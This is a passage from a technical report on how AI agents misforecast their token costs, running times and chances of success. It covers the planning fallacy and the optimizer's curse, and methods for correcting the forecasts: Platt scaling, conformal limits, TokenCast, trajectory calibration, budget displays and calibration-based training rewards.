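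The same objection applies to BAGEN, in which Lin and colleagues told agents to keep their ranges as tight as possible. For a skewed cost, the tightest range surrounds the most likely value and leaves out the long tail of high costs. With $\sigma = 1$, the shortest range that contains half of all outcomes runs from 0.13 to 1.05 times the median. The actual cost is above that range 48% of the time and below it only 2% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.34$, those figures are about 35% and 15%. An honest agent that followed the instructions could therefore forecast too low much more often than too high. The effect was probably smaller in the Sokoban puzzles, where a cap of 2,500 tokens cut off the tail.

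A study could settle whether the forecasts are biased by asking for the median cost and counting how many runs cost more. Ouyang and colleagues asked for the median but don't report this count. If the forecasts for their 144 coding tasks were unbiased medians, about half of the runs should cost more than forecast, and the share would usually fall between 42% and 58%. A share of 70% would be clear evidence of bias.

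Skew can't explain one error in the agents' ranges. They should have contained 90% of outcomes, whatever the shape of the distribution, but contained only about half. The misses were probably mostly underestimates, because a typical miss was 315,000 tokens outside the range. A run can exceed any range by that much, but it can fall that far below a range only if the range starts above 315,000 tokens.

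Skew can also make honest forecasts look pessimistic. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 overestimated their running times by average factors of 1.4 and 1.3, and about two thirds of their forecasts were too long. Honest forecasts of the mean would produce much the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's average factor of 3 is harder to explain this way, because it would require a $\sigma$ of about 1.5, and the scatter of Sol's errors suggests about 1.2.

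### What each cause would predict

If at least part of the error is real, a good explanation has to fit more than one measurement. The table compares five possible causes with four findings: underestimates of token use on coding tasks, underestimates in BAGEN (which counts only new tokens), overestimates of time by the leading agents, and overconfidence about success.

| Possible cause | Low token forecasts | Low forecasts of new tokens | Long time forecasts | Overconfidence |
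|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring re-read text | Yes | No | No | No |
| No feedback on own costs | Either direction | Either direction | Either direction | Either direction |
| Borrowing human durations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Planning for no failures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choosing the best-looking plan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If agents leave re-read text out of their forecasts, that would explain why input forecasts were further off than output forecasts. But this can't be the only cause. Output forecasts, which re-reading doesn't affect, were also too low on expensive tasks, and leaving out re-read text can't explain the low forecasts in BAGEN either.

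The agents in BAGEN also saw how many tokens each finished turn had used, so they should have had a fair idea of how many a turn takes. A low forecast therefore suggests that they expected too few further turns. In the warehouse task, however, the number of turns is fixed, so an agent whose dollar forecast was too low must have underestimated its spending per turn.

*How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026), an article from a Stanford lab involved in the coding study, gives two reasons why agents can't predict their token use. Agents can't know in advance how much context will build up, and runs vary by chance. These reasons explain why forecasts are imprecise but not why they are low.

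A lack of feedback also doesn't explain why forecasts would be low. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks but never compares its cost forecasts with the actual costs, it does nothing to make the forecasts accurate, but the errors could go in either direction. There is some evidence that feedback matters. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban logs that included the actual remaining costs, and the share of its forecast ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47%. This shows that a model can learn some of what it was missing, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge had made its forecasts low.

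Borrowing human durations from text could only partly explain why agents' time forecasts are too long, since agents expect a professional to take several times as long as they will. It would not explain low token forecasts, because models have seen little text about how many tokens a person uses to fix a bug and so have no human figure to borrow. One untested conjecture is that agents forecast tokens as if they worked the way people do. A developer who has read a file usually remembers roughly what is in it, and a plan based on that habit would leave out most of the repeat views that make agents' runs expensive.

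### Plans in which nothing fails

An agent that lists the steps of a task and adds up their costs will underestimate the total if it leaves out the steps that go wrong. The same omission makes it too confident that it will succeed, but the two errors can differ greatly in size.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which works 95% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that ignores failures will forecast certain success in 20 steps. What actually happens depends on whether it notices a failure and how much work it has to redo:

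| When a step fails | Actual success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never notices | 36% | 20 |
| It notices half the time and retries the step | 59% | 20.5 |
| It always notices and retries the step | 100% | 21.1 |
| It always notices but has to start over | 100% | 35.8 |

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and an agent's forecast assumes that no step will fail. Without retries, the chance of completing the task is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. If the agent notices every failure and retries until the step succeeds, each step takes an average of $1/0.95$ attempts, so the expected total rises only from 20 attempts to about 21. If the agent notices and retries only half of its failures, its forecast is 41 percentage points too high for success but less than 3% too low for attempts. An observer might conclude that this agent judges costs well and benefits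 badly, although both errors come from leaving failures out of the forecast.

The opposite happens when failures are obvious but take many steps to repair. An agent that has to start over after every failure eventually succeeds, as it forecast, but it needs 35.8 steps instead of 20. Its token forecast is even further off if most tokens come from re-reading a growing history, because 35.8 steps then use more than three times as many tokens as 20.

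Coding agents face both kinds of failure. A failing test is easy to notice and the mistake may take one more edit to fix, but a misunderstood bug report may go unnoticed until the final tests or force the agent to start over. The example also assumes that failures are independent. In a real run, one wrong idea about the bug can make many steps fail, so retrying the same step may not help.

The evidence that agents plan this way is indirect. Expensive runs contain many repeated views and edits of the same files, which few plans would include, and this supports the idea. But when Bai and colleagues told agents to consider how many rounds of debugging and testing they would need, the forecasts were still low. A reminder may not be enough, though, because an agent could still allow for one round when it needs five.

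The agents' written reasoning before each forecast would be better evidence. Researchers could count how often it mentions possible failures and check whether agents that mention more of them forecast higher costs.

### How people misjudge their own projects

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans and how the work would go, while only 3% were about possible problems and 7% were about past projects. But students who finished on time were no more likely to mention past projects than those who were late, so the thoughts alone don't show what caused the bias.

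In an earlier study in the same paper, 37 students predicted when they would submit their final-year theses. Those who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Only 30% of all students met their own best estimate. Skew could explain part of this, since students may have given the most likely date, and a few very late theses would raise the average above it.

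The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only 49% finished by that date. Skew can't explain this, because almost everyone should meet an accurate worst-case date, however skewed the distribution. In a second study, students were 74% certain on average that they would finish a school project by the predicted time, but only 37% did. The stated probability removes the ambiguity about which point on the distribution the forecast represents.

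Both questions would work for agents, which could state a worst-case cost or the chance that a run will cost less than its forecast. The 95th percentiles that Ouyang and colleagues collected are close to worst-case forecasts, and counting how many runs exceeded them would be a good test of bias.

The students were optimistic, but those who predicted longer times for their theses generally took longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, about twice the best correlation for agents' token forecasts. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same optimistic bias, cites studies that found it in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

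In people, the bias seems to depend on whose task it is. Observers in a study by Buehler and colleagues overestimated how long someone else would take to finish a task. Agents don't show such a clear difference. The coding prompt in BAGEN described the run as the work of "the agent", and the forecast ranges were still mostly too low. The forecasters in the study by Kaddour and colleagues judged another agent's work and were highly overconfident. The agents' errors are therefore unlikely to come from a wish to think well of themselves, although neither experiment directly compared forecasts for work framed as the forecaster's own with forecasts for work framed as another agent's.

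People also have records that agents usually lack. Students in a classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, so they were optimistic despite knowing about the problem. In an experiment, the bias disappeared when students were told to connect their past experience with the new forecast. An agent normally begins a run with no memory of what earlier runs required. Even if its forecasts look like a student's, it may never have had the kind of evidence that the student ignored.

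According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. Training that rewards only finished tasks isn't exactly like either payment, but it doesn't reward accurate forecasts.

Large public projects are a closer parallel, because their planners forecast both benefits and costs. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, found that such projects tend to cost more and bring fewer benefits than planned. Their sample covers 2,062 projects in 104 countries, including bridges, dams, railways and power plants, according to Conversable Economist's *infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). On average, planners overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. Human planners therefore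 don't fit the simple claim either, since they are too optimistic about benefits as well as costs.

Some of that optimism may be deliberate. Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters of a large project may understate its cost to win approval. The agents in the coding study had no obvious motive to do this, because their forecasts didn't affect whether they got the work.

### Choosing the plan with the best forecast

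Governments tend to approve the projects with the best forecasts, and this makes the forecasts for approved projects too optimistic even if planners are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that every forecast contains some error, and the option that looks best is more likely than the others to have an error in its favour.

The same applies to an agent that compares several plans and chooses the one it forecasts will use the fewest tokens. Suppose three plans would each use 1 million tokens, and the agent's forecasts are right on average, with a standard deviation of 300,000. The lowest of three such forecasts is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low, so the agent will on average expect its chosen plan to use about 745,000 tokens. With 30 plans, the lowest forecast would be about two standard deviations too low.

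The effect shrinks when the plans differ in how many tokens they need, because the agent then often picks the plan that really needs the fewest. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. If each plan needs one standard deviation more tokens than the next, the chosen forecast is 0.54 standard deviations too low (162,000 tokens in the example), not 0.22 as first reported. If the gap is two standard deviations, the chosen forecast is 0.21 too low, not 0.05, even though the agent picks the right plan 92% of the time.

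Selection can also distort forecasts of success and cost by different amounts. Suppose an agent chooses among three equally good plans by their expected net value, $pB - C$, with a success worth \$20. Its forecasts of $p$ have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, or \$4 in value, and its cost forecasts have one of \$1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the combined standard deviation is

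$$\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} \approx \$4.12,$$

so the chosen plan looks about \$3.50 better than it is. This optimism divides in proportion to the variances, 16 to 1. About \$3.30 of it comes from success, which makes the agent overconfident by about 16 points, and only \$0.21 from cost. For a less valuable task, the cost error would make up a larger share.

It isn't clear how much this contributes to the errors in the experiments. Bai and colleagues told agents to consider several ways of fixing each bug before estimating. An agent that estimated the cost of three fixes and reported the lowest estimate would forecast too low, but the instructions didn't require that, and they don't report how many approaches the agents compared. Selection between tasks can't have contributed, because the researchers asked for forecasts on all 500 tasks and ran every one. A company that runs only the tasks with the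 best forecasts should expect those forecasts to be more optimistic than the ones in that experiment.

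## Can forecasts be corrected without retraining the agent?

Users can correct biased forecasts without knowing what causes the bias. They need a record of earlier forecasts and outcomes, and the next tasks have to resemble the earlier ones.

### Rescaling forecasts of success

The usual correction for probabilities is Platt scaling. A common form converts a forecast $p$ to log odds, adjusts them with a straight line and converts the result back to a probability $p'$:

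$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

Logistic regression finds the $a$ and $b$ that make the successes and failures on past tasks most likely. The average corrected forecast on those tasks then equals their success rate, so the forecasts for them are no longer too high overall.

Suppose an agent typically forecasts 73% and succeeds 35% of the time. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1.61$, the correction divides the odds by five. A forecast of 73% becomes 35%, 90% becomes 64% and 50% becomes 17%. If the forecasts contain little information about which tasks will succeed, the fitted $a$ will be much smaller. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = -0.82$, 73% still becomes 35%, but 90% becomes only 41% and 50% becomes 31%. These corrected forecasts are about right on average, but they hardly differ between tasks.

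As long as $a$ is positive, the correction keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Before its runs, Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on average, but it succeeded 22% of the time. Replacing every forecast with 22% would cut its Brier score from 0.77 to 0.17, but wouldn't help anyone decide which tasks to give the model.

Corrected forecasts can still help someone decide whether to use the agent at all. If a success is worth \$20 and an attempt costs \$5, a task is worth attempting when its chance of success is above 25%. Corrected forecasts of 31% to 41% would justify attempting every task at that price, but none if an attempt cost \$9.

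### Rescaling forecasts of cost

For costs, the same idea works on logarithms. A regression on past tasks gives

$$\log \hat A = a + b \log F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat A = e^{a} F^{b},$$

where $F$ is the agent's forecast and $\hat A$ the corrected one. With $b = 1$, this multiplies every forecast by the same number. A larger $b$ helps when the agent underestimates expensive tasks by a larger factor than cheap ones. In an earlier example, an agent forecast 0.4 million and 0.8 million tokens for tasks that took 0.5 million and 5 million, and no single multiplier could fix both. A log-linear correction with $b \approx 3.3$ gets both exactly right.

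A line can always pass through two points, so an exact fit to both is little evidence that the correction works. With this slope, doubling the forecast multiplies the corrected forecast by ten, so a forecast of 1.6 million would become 50 million. A reliable correction needs data from many past tasks and shouldn't be applied far beyond the range they cover.

The correction removes the average bias on the log scale but leaves most of the scatter if the forecasts are weak. A fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the spread in log costs remains, where $r$ is the correlation between the logarithms of forecast and actual cost. The best correlation Bai and colleagues found for token forecasts was 0.39. If the correlation between logarithms were also 0.39, 92% of the spread would remain.

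The corrected forecast is also roughly a median, so a total budget made by adding up corrected forecasts would be too low. If the remaining errors follow a bell curve on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.92, a company would have to multiply its corrected forecasts by about 1.5 to get the mean.

Like Platt scaling, the log-linear correction keeps tasks in the same order if its slope is positive. A company could change the order by fitting separate corrections for different kinds of task. If an agent underestimates search tasks by a factor of four and coding tasks by a factor of two, separate corrections would move some search tasks above coding tasks, though the order within each kind would stay the same.

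Together, the two corrections could fix the agent's forecast of the average net value of an attempt. The agent in the first section's worked example forecast a gain of \$12.60 per attempt when the true average was \$2.00. With enough past tasks, rescaling its success and cost forecasts would bring the average forecast down to about \$2.00, but the rescaled forecasts would not show which attempts were likely to make money.

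### Telling the agent to look for bugs

A better prompt can lower overconfidence without any record of past outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues had agents review finished fixes using two different prompts. With one, they asked for the probability that the fix was correct. With the other, they told the agent that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and to report them before giving a probability.

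| Model | ECE, ordinary → bug-finding | AUROC, ordinary → bug-finding | Drop in estimate, good fixes | Drop in estimate, failed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by almost the same amount for successful and failed fixes, so it did little more than shift them all down. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates worked much better, cutting the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

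The ECE of 0.01 is probably too low. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the scaling on different tasks from the ones they tested it on. If they had fitted it on half of their 100 tasks and tested it on the other half, the two halves' success rates would typically have differed by 7 or 8 percentage points. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate, so an ECE of 0.01 would have required luck.

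The prompt lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for failed fixes than for good ones, so it may have done something that rescaling can't. In one task, an agent tried to make the website OpenLibrary show an additional book identifier, but its fix failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a plausible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out.

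However, the larger drops for failed fixes could be due to chance ($p = 0.18$ for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Claude's AUROC with the bug-finding prompt was 0.64, the same as for its forecasts before the run. The extra checking also more than doubled the cost of a review, from \$0.23 to \$0.52.

With the bug-finding prompt, all three models agreed in 44% of cases on whether the task would succeed, down from 87% for the forecasts made before the run. When they agreed, they were correct 38% of the time, up from 13%.

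Someone who has past outcomes can rescale an agent's forecasts to correct their average level, so it makes sense to choose a prompt or method by how well it ranks tasks and ignore its bias. The method that ranked tasks best for GPT-5.2-Codex (AUROC 0.68) and Claude (0.65) was to take the higher of the forecast before the run and the ordinary estimate after it. It was also the most overconfident of the six methods compared. The comparison used only 100 tasks, so this method may have ranked best by chance.

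### Upper limits from past runs

To set a spending limit, a user needs an amount that the run probably won't exceed, not a best guess. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate ranges, can provide that amount. It works even if the forecasts are badly biased or the costs are very skewed.

Suppose a company has forecast and actual token counts for 99 comparable tasks. It divides each forecast by the actual count and sorts the ratios from smallest to largest. To get a 90% upper limit for a new task, it divides the new forecast by the tenth-smallest ratio. If that ratio is 0.25, a forecast of 400,000 tokens gives a limit of 1.6 million.

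This works because the new task's ratio is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places among the sorted ratios. It has a 10% chance of landing in one of the lowest ten, and only then will the cost exceed the limit. In general, with $n$ past tasks and an accepted chance $\alpha$ of exceeding the limit,

$$\text{limit} = \frac{F}{r_{(k)}}, \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor,$$

where $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest ratio and the brackets mean rounding down. A 90% limit requires at least nine past tasks and a 99% limit at least 99. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past tasks. With one particular set of 99, the true rate would usually be between about 84% and 95%.

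The method doesn't control how far a task can exceed its limit. In this example, one task in ten will use more than 1.6 million tokens, and that task could use 2 million or 20 million. Bad forecasts also make the limits less useful, because if the ratios vary widely, the tenth-smallest will be far below the typical one and the limit will be far above what most tasks use.

The guarantee holds only if the new task is like a random draw from the same source as the old ones. A new harness can break this assumption. Qwen3.8-27B's median coding run used about two and a half times as many tokens in DeepSeek's harness as in OpenHands. If the agent's forecasts stayed the same after such a switch, the tenth-smallest ratio would fall from 0.25 to about 0.1, and the correct limit would rise from 1.6 million tokens to 4 million. If the typical ratio before the switch was 0.5 and the ratios were lognormally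 distributed, the old limit would hold for only about a third of tasks instead of 90%.

A new model or a change in how users choose tasks can cause the same problem. Old runs that hit a token cap also make the limit too low.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit is only guaranteed to hold on average over all tasks. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that the average can hide ranges that are too wide for easy prompts and too narrow for hard ones, and notes that an exact guarantee for each case is impossible without strong assumptions. For example, if 80% of tasks were small, a limit that held for 98% of small tasks and only 58% of large ones would still hold for 90% overall, but it would fail most often on the large tasks, which cost the most. Separate limits for small and large forecasts would help, though each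 group would need enough past tasks.

### Updating a token forecast during the run

Rescaling and conformal limits start from the agent's own forecast. TokenCast, a statistical predictor that Ouyang and colleagues trained on logs of past runs, makes a separate forecast and updates it after every call to the language model. It consists of small decision-tree models, so it doesn't call the language model itself. Its inputs include the task description, the size of recent calls, test results, the items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress.

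The main idea is to describe each part of a run by the number of calls $n$, the growth in input length $g$, and the remaining cost $b$ beyond re-reading the starting input. If part A starts with an input of $L$ tokens and part B follows it, the total cost is

$$C = (n_A + n_B)L + b_A + b_B + n_B\,g_A.$$

The last term is the cost of re-reading in part B the tokens that part A added. The earlier 30-turn run started with 5,000 tokens and added 2,000 per turn. If part A is the first 10 turns, it adds 20,000 tokens, and part B re-reads them in each of its 20 turns. These re-reads account for 400,000 of the run's 1.02 million input tokens. A predictor that forecast the two parts separately and ignored this term would leave out those 400,000 tokens.

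TokenCast forecasts how many tokens a run has yet to use, both directly and by combining a forecast for the next part of the run with one for the rest. Another small model uses both results to make the final forecast. The table compares TokenCast's average errors on coding tasks with those of the agents' own forecasts, in thousands of tokens. Forecasts made during a run cover only the tokens still to come. The last column shows the error from always forecasting the median number of tokens that past runs still had to use.

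| Model | Before: agent | Before: TokenCast | During: agent | During: TokenCast | During: past median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152 | 144 | 126 | 80 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 151 | 122 | 89 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 164 | 158 | 132 | 70 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 195 | 213 | 158 | 106 | 177 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 221 | 192 | 173 | 124 | 198 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 265 | 272 | 214 | 152 | 218 |

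Before the run, TokenCast and the agents were about equally accurate. During the run, TokenCast's errors were 27% to 47% smaller. The agents had the record of the run so far, yet their forecasts were only 2% to 13% more accurate than the past median, which ignores the current run. They evidently used the record poorly, since TokenCast made much more accurate forecasts from the same kind of evidence.

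Ouyang and colleagues describe in detail two runs in which TokenCast raised its forecast of total token use after a setback. On the long-document question discussed earlier, it raised the forecast from 526,000 to 835,000 tokens after Qwen3.8-27B's first attempt to save its answer failed, and the run used 787,000. In a coding run that used 243,000 tokens, it raised the forecast to 282,000 when an incompatible library blocked a test, then lowered it to 252,000 after the agent found a workaround.

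TokenCast also gives 90% ranges, which it widens using its errors on separate past tasks, much as conformal prediction does. The ranges it gave before the run contained 82% of outcomes, compared with 52.7% for the agents' ranges, but were more than twice as wide. For ranges given during the run, the figures were 91% and 77%. This comparison favours TokenCast because the agents' ranges were not widened using past runs, a correction that might have closed much of the gap.

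TokenCast took a total of 33 milliseconds per run to update its forecast after every call, in runs with a median length of about two minutes. Asking the agent for forecasts instead can use more tokens than the work itself. When Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-5.4's own forecasts to decide whether to stop its coding runs, the forecasts used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, compared with 134,000 for the work.

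TokenCast's main weakness is that it needs past runs from a similar setting. When it was trained on runs in DeepSeek's harness and tested on OpenHands, the forecasts it made before a run were 4% less accurate than the past median, and those it made during a run were 4% more accurate. When it was trained on OpenHands runs, they were 17% and 25% more accurate. On new kinds of task, its errors during the run were 47% larger than those of the agents' own forecasts. With ten tasks of the new kind to learn from, its errors were 9% smaller than the agents', and with twenty, 15% smaller. The agent's own forecast is therefore the better choice for the first few tasks in a new setting.

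### Estimating success from the run's token probabilities

A similar approach can estimate success after a run. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some providers reveal these probabilities. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses them in a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which summarises a whole run in 48 numbers. Five of these describe only the run's length in steps and tokens. The rest describe the token probabilities, including how they change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, and their values in the first and last steps.

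A logistic regression fitted to past runs then turns these numbers into a probability of success. Unlike Platt scaling, it can change the ranking of tasks, because it uses information that the agent's stated confidence may not reflect. Zhang and colleagues tested it with agents that answer questions by writing code and searching the web. The table compares the version that drops unhelpful features with the confidence the agents stated at the end.

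| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The improved ranking on the first two benchmarks matters more, because rescaling the forecasts could not have produced it. On HLE, nearly all of the improvement is in the average level of the forecasts. The published scores imply that the agent answered about a tenth of these questions correctly, so forecasting 10% every time would give a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the new method's.

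Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at zero. Temperature scaling can pull overconfident forecasts towards 50% but never below it, so it was unlikely to work well on HLE, where its ECE was still 0.44. Platt scaling of the stated confidence would have been a fairer comparison.

When Zhang and colleagues combined seven benchmarks, using only the five length features gave an AUROC of 0.78, and using all 48 features gave 0.84. Some of this performance probably comes from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones, since run length differs between them. That could also explain why both figures are higher than the full method's results on SimpleQA, GPQA and HLE.

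The method can lose its calibration on a new benchmark but keep its ability to rank successes above failures. After training on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HLE was 0.50 instead of 0.03, but its AUROC was still 0.64. Platt scaling on a few dozen HLE results would probably fix most of the calibration error. The move from SimpleQA to GPQA was worse, because the AUROC also fell, from 0.71 to 0.63.

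GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that often require several tools, is the closest of this study's benchmarks to ordinary agent work. After training on the seven other benchmarks, the method had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.65 on GAIA. Training on GAIA itself gave a slightly worse ECE (0.14) but a better AUROC (0.69).

Unlike TokenCast, this method needs the complete run, so it can help a user decide whether to trust an answer but not whether to pay for it. It also needs the token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and several open-weight models but none of Anthropic's or Google's. No study has compared the method with stated confidence on long coding runs like those of Kaddour and colleagues.

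### Showing the agent its budget

A simpler idea is to keep telling the agent how much of its budget it has used. Liu and colleagues tested this on search agents with a display called the Budget Tracker. It starts with guidelines for using tools at different budget levels and updates the call counts after every tool result.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for all three models on all three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues explain that agents without it often stopped because they thought they had a good enough answer or were stuck, and didn't realise how many calls they had left. With a limit of ten, the tracker led Gemini 2.5 Pro to make more searches per question (8.5 instead of 7.9) and open more pages (1.1 instead of 0.6).

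A system called BATS adds planning and checking to the tracker. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each condition in the question. It then decides, based on the remaining budget, whether to accept the answer, investigate further or try another approach. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.6% correctly with the tracker alone and 18.7% with BATS. When BATS kept making new attempts until the budget ran out, accuracy rose to 24.6%.

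These experiments measured accuracy and spending, and the agents never had to forecast how many calls they would need. The tracker shows how many calls an agent is allowed to make, not how many the task requires. An agent with 60 searches left sees the same display whether it needs five more or 200.

A display could still make an agent's usage easier to predict if agents use most of whatever they are allowed. With the tracker and a limit of ten searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 85% of them on average, so the limit was a fairly good forecast. But with a limit of 100, an agent may find its answer after 15 searches or use all 100, and it would still have to estimate which is more likely.

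## Can agents be trained to forecast better?

Rescaling, statistical predictors and budget displays don't change the agent's own forecasting. Training could improve it, but the usual reward doesn't encourage honest forecasts. In reinforcement learning, a model typically receives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. If it also states a confidence $c$, its average reward is its true chance of success $p$, whatever $c$ is. An agent that says 99% before every task therefore gets the same average reward as an equally capable agent that reports its confidence honestly.

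Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its forecasts worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The trained model answered 63% correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that reported 100% confidence every time would get the same scores. On six other sets of questions, its ECE rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after.

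### Rewards that make honesty pay

The Brier score can serve as a reward if its sign is reversed. An agent that states confidence $c$ then earns $-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average reward is

$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the term before it is highest, at zero, when $c = p$. An agent with a 35% chance of success loses 0.23 on average if it says 35%, and 0.37 if it says 73%.

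For costs, the counterpart is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. Suppose a user wants a forecast $F$ that the actual cost $A$ will stay below with probability $\tau$. The loss is

$$L_\tau(F, A) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(A-F) & \text{if } A \ge F,\\ (1-\tau)(F-A) & \text{if } A < F.\end{cases}$$

Raising the forecast by one token adds $1-\tau$ to the loss when the forecast is too high and subtracts $\tau$ when it is too low. These effects balance on average when the probability that the agent uses fewer tokens than forecast is $\tau$.

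For example, suppose a task has a 60% chance of using 300,000 tokens, a 25% chance of using 500,000 and a 15% chance of using 2 million:

| Forecast | Average loss for a median ($\tau = 0.5$) | Average loss for a 90% limit ($\tau = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 152,500 | 274,500 |
| 500,000 | 172,500 | 214,500 |
| 2,000,000 | 697,500 | 139,500 |

The agent scores best by forecasting 300,000 tokens when the user asks for a median and 2 million when the user asks for a 90% limit. It no longer has to guess whether the user wants the most likely value, the median or the mean. Scoring the logarithms of token counts, rather than the counts themselves, would keep a few huge tasks from dominating training without changing which forecast is best.

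### Calibration rewards for single answers

If a model is rewarded only for calibration, it can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding the ordinary reward for correctness, for a total of $Y - (c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability $p$ of being correct, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model should always give the answer it rates most likely to be correct.

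The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't work here because its penalties have no limit. An honest model with probability $p$ of being right would receive an average reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. On those questions, the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report zero confidence, for a reward of zero.

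The table compares the combined reward with two alternatives. In one, a second copy of the model learned to predict whether the first copy's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate forecaster | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
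| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy, and its advantage over the separate forecaster was largest on unfamiliar questions, though an ECE of 0.21 is still high. On maths problems, the combined reward lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate forecaster matched that ECE and ranked the answers better (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67).

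The reward affected calibration much more than instructions to think about uncertainty did. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37, which fell to 0.34 when it was told to analyse its uncertainty. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

### Training on how the whole run ends

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, describes an experiment that scored the confidence an agent stated at every step against the final outcome of that attempt. The agent, again built on Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in a text simulator called ALFWorld. It trained for 120 rounds, making six attempts at each of four tasks per round.

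The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of the six. A step at time $t$ in attempt $i$ gets the credit

$$(Y_i - \bar Y) + (r_{i,t} - \bar r), \qquad r_{i,t} \approx 1 - (c_{i,t} - Y_i)^2,$$

where the bars denote averages over the group. The first bracket rewards success and the second rewards accurate confidence. The full reward also includes small terms for stating the confidence in the right format and for keeping the forecasts spread out. There were four versions of the calibration reward, plus a control that rewarded success and format but not calibration.

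A high AUROC can be misleading here because failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so a late step is more likely to come from a failure. A rule that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than that of any trained agent. On the first three steps, the rule was no better than chance, so those steps are a fairer test. The study also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, to separate the quality of an attempt from the difficulty of the task.

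| Measure | Before training | Control | Calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first three steps, same task | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |

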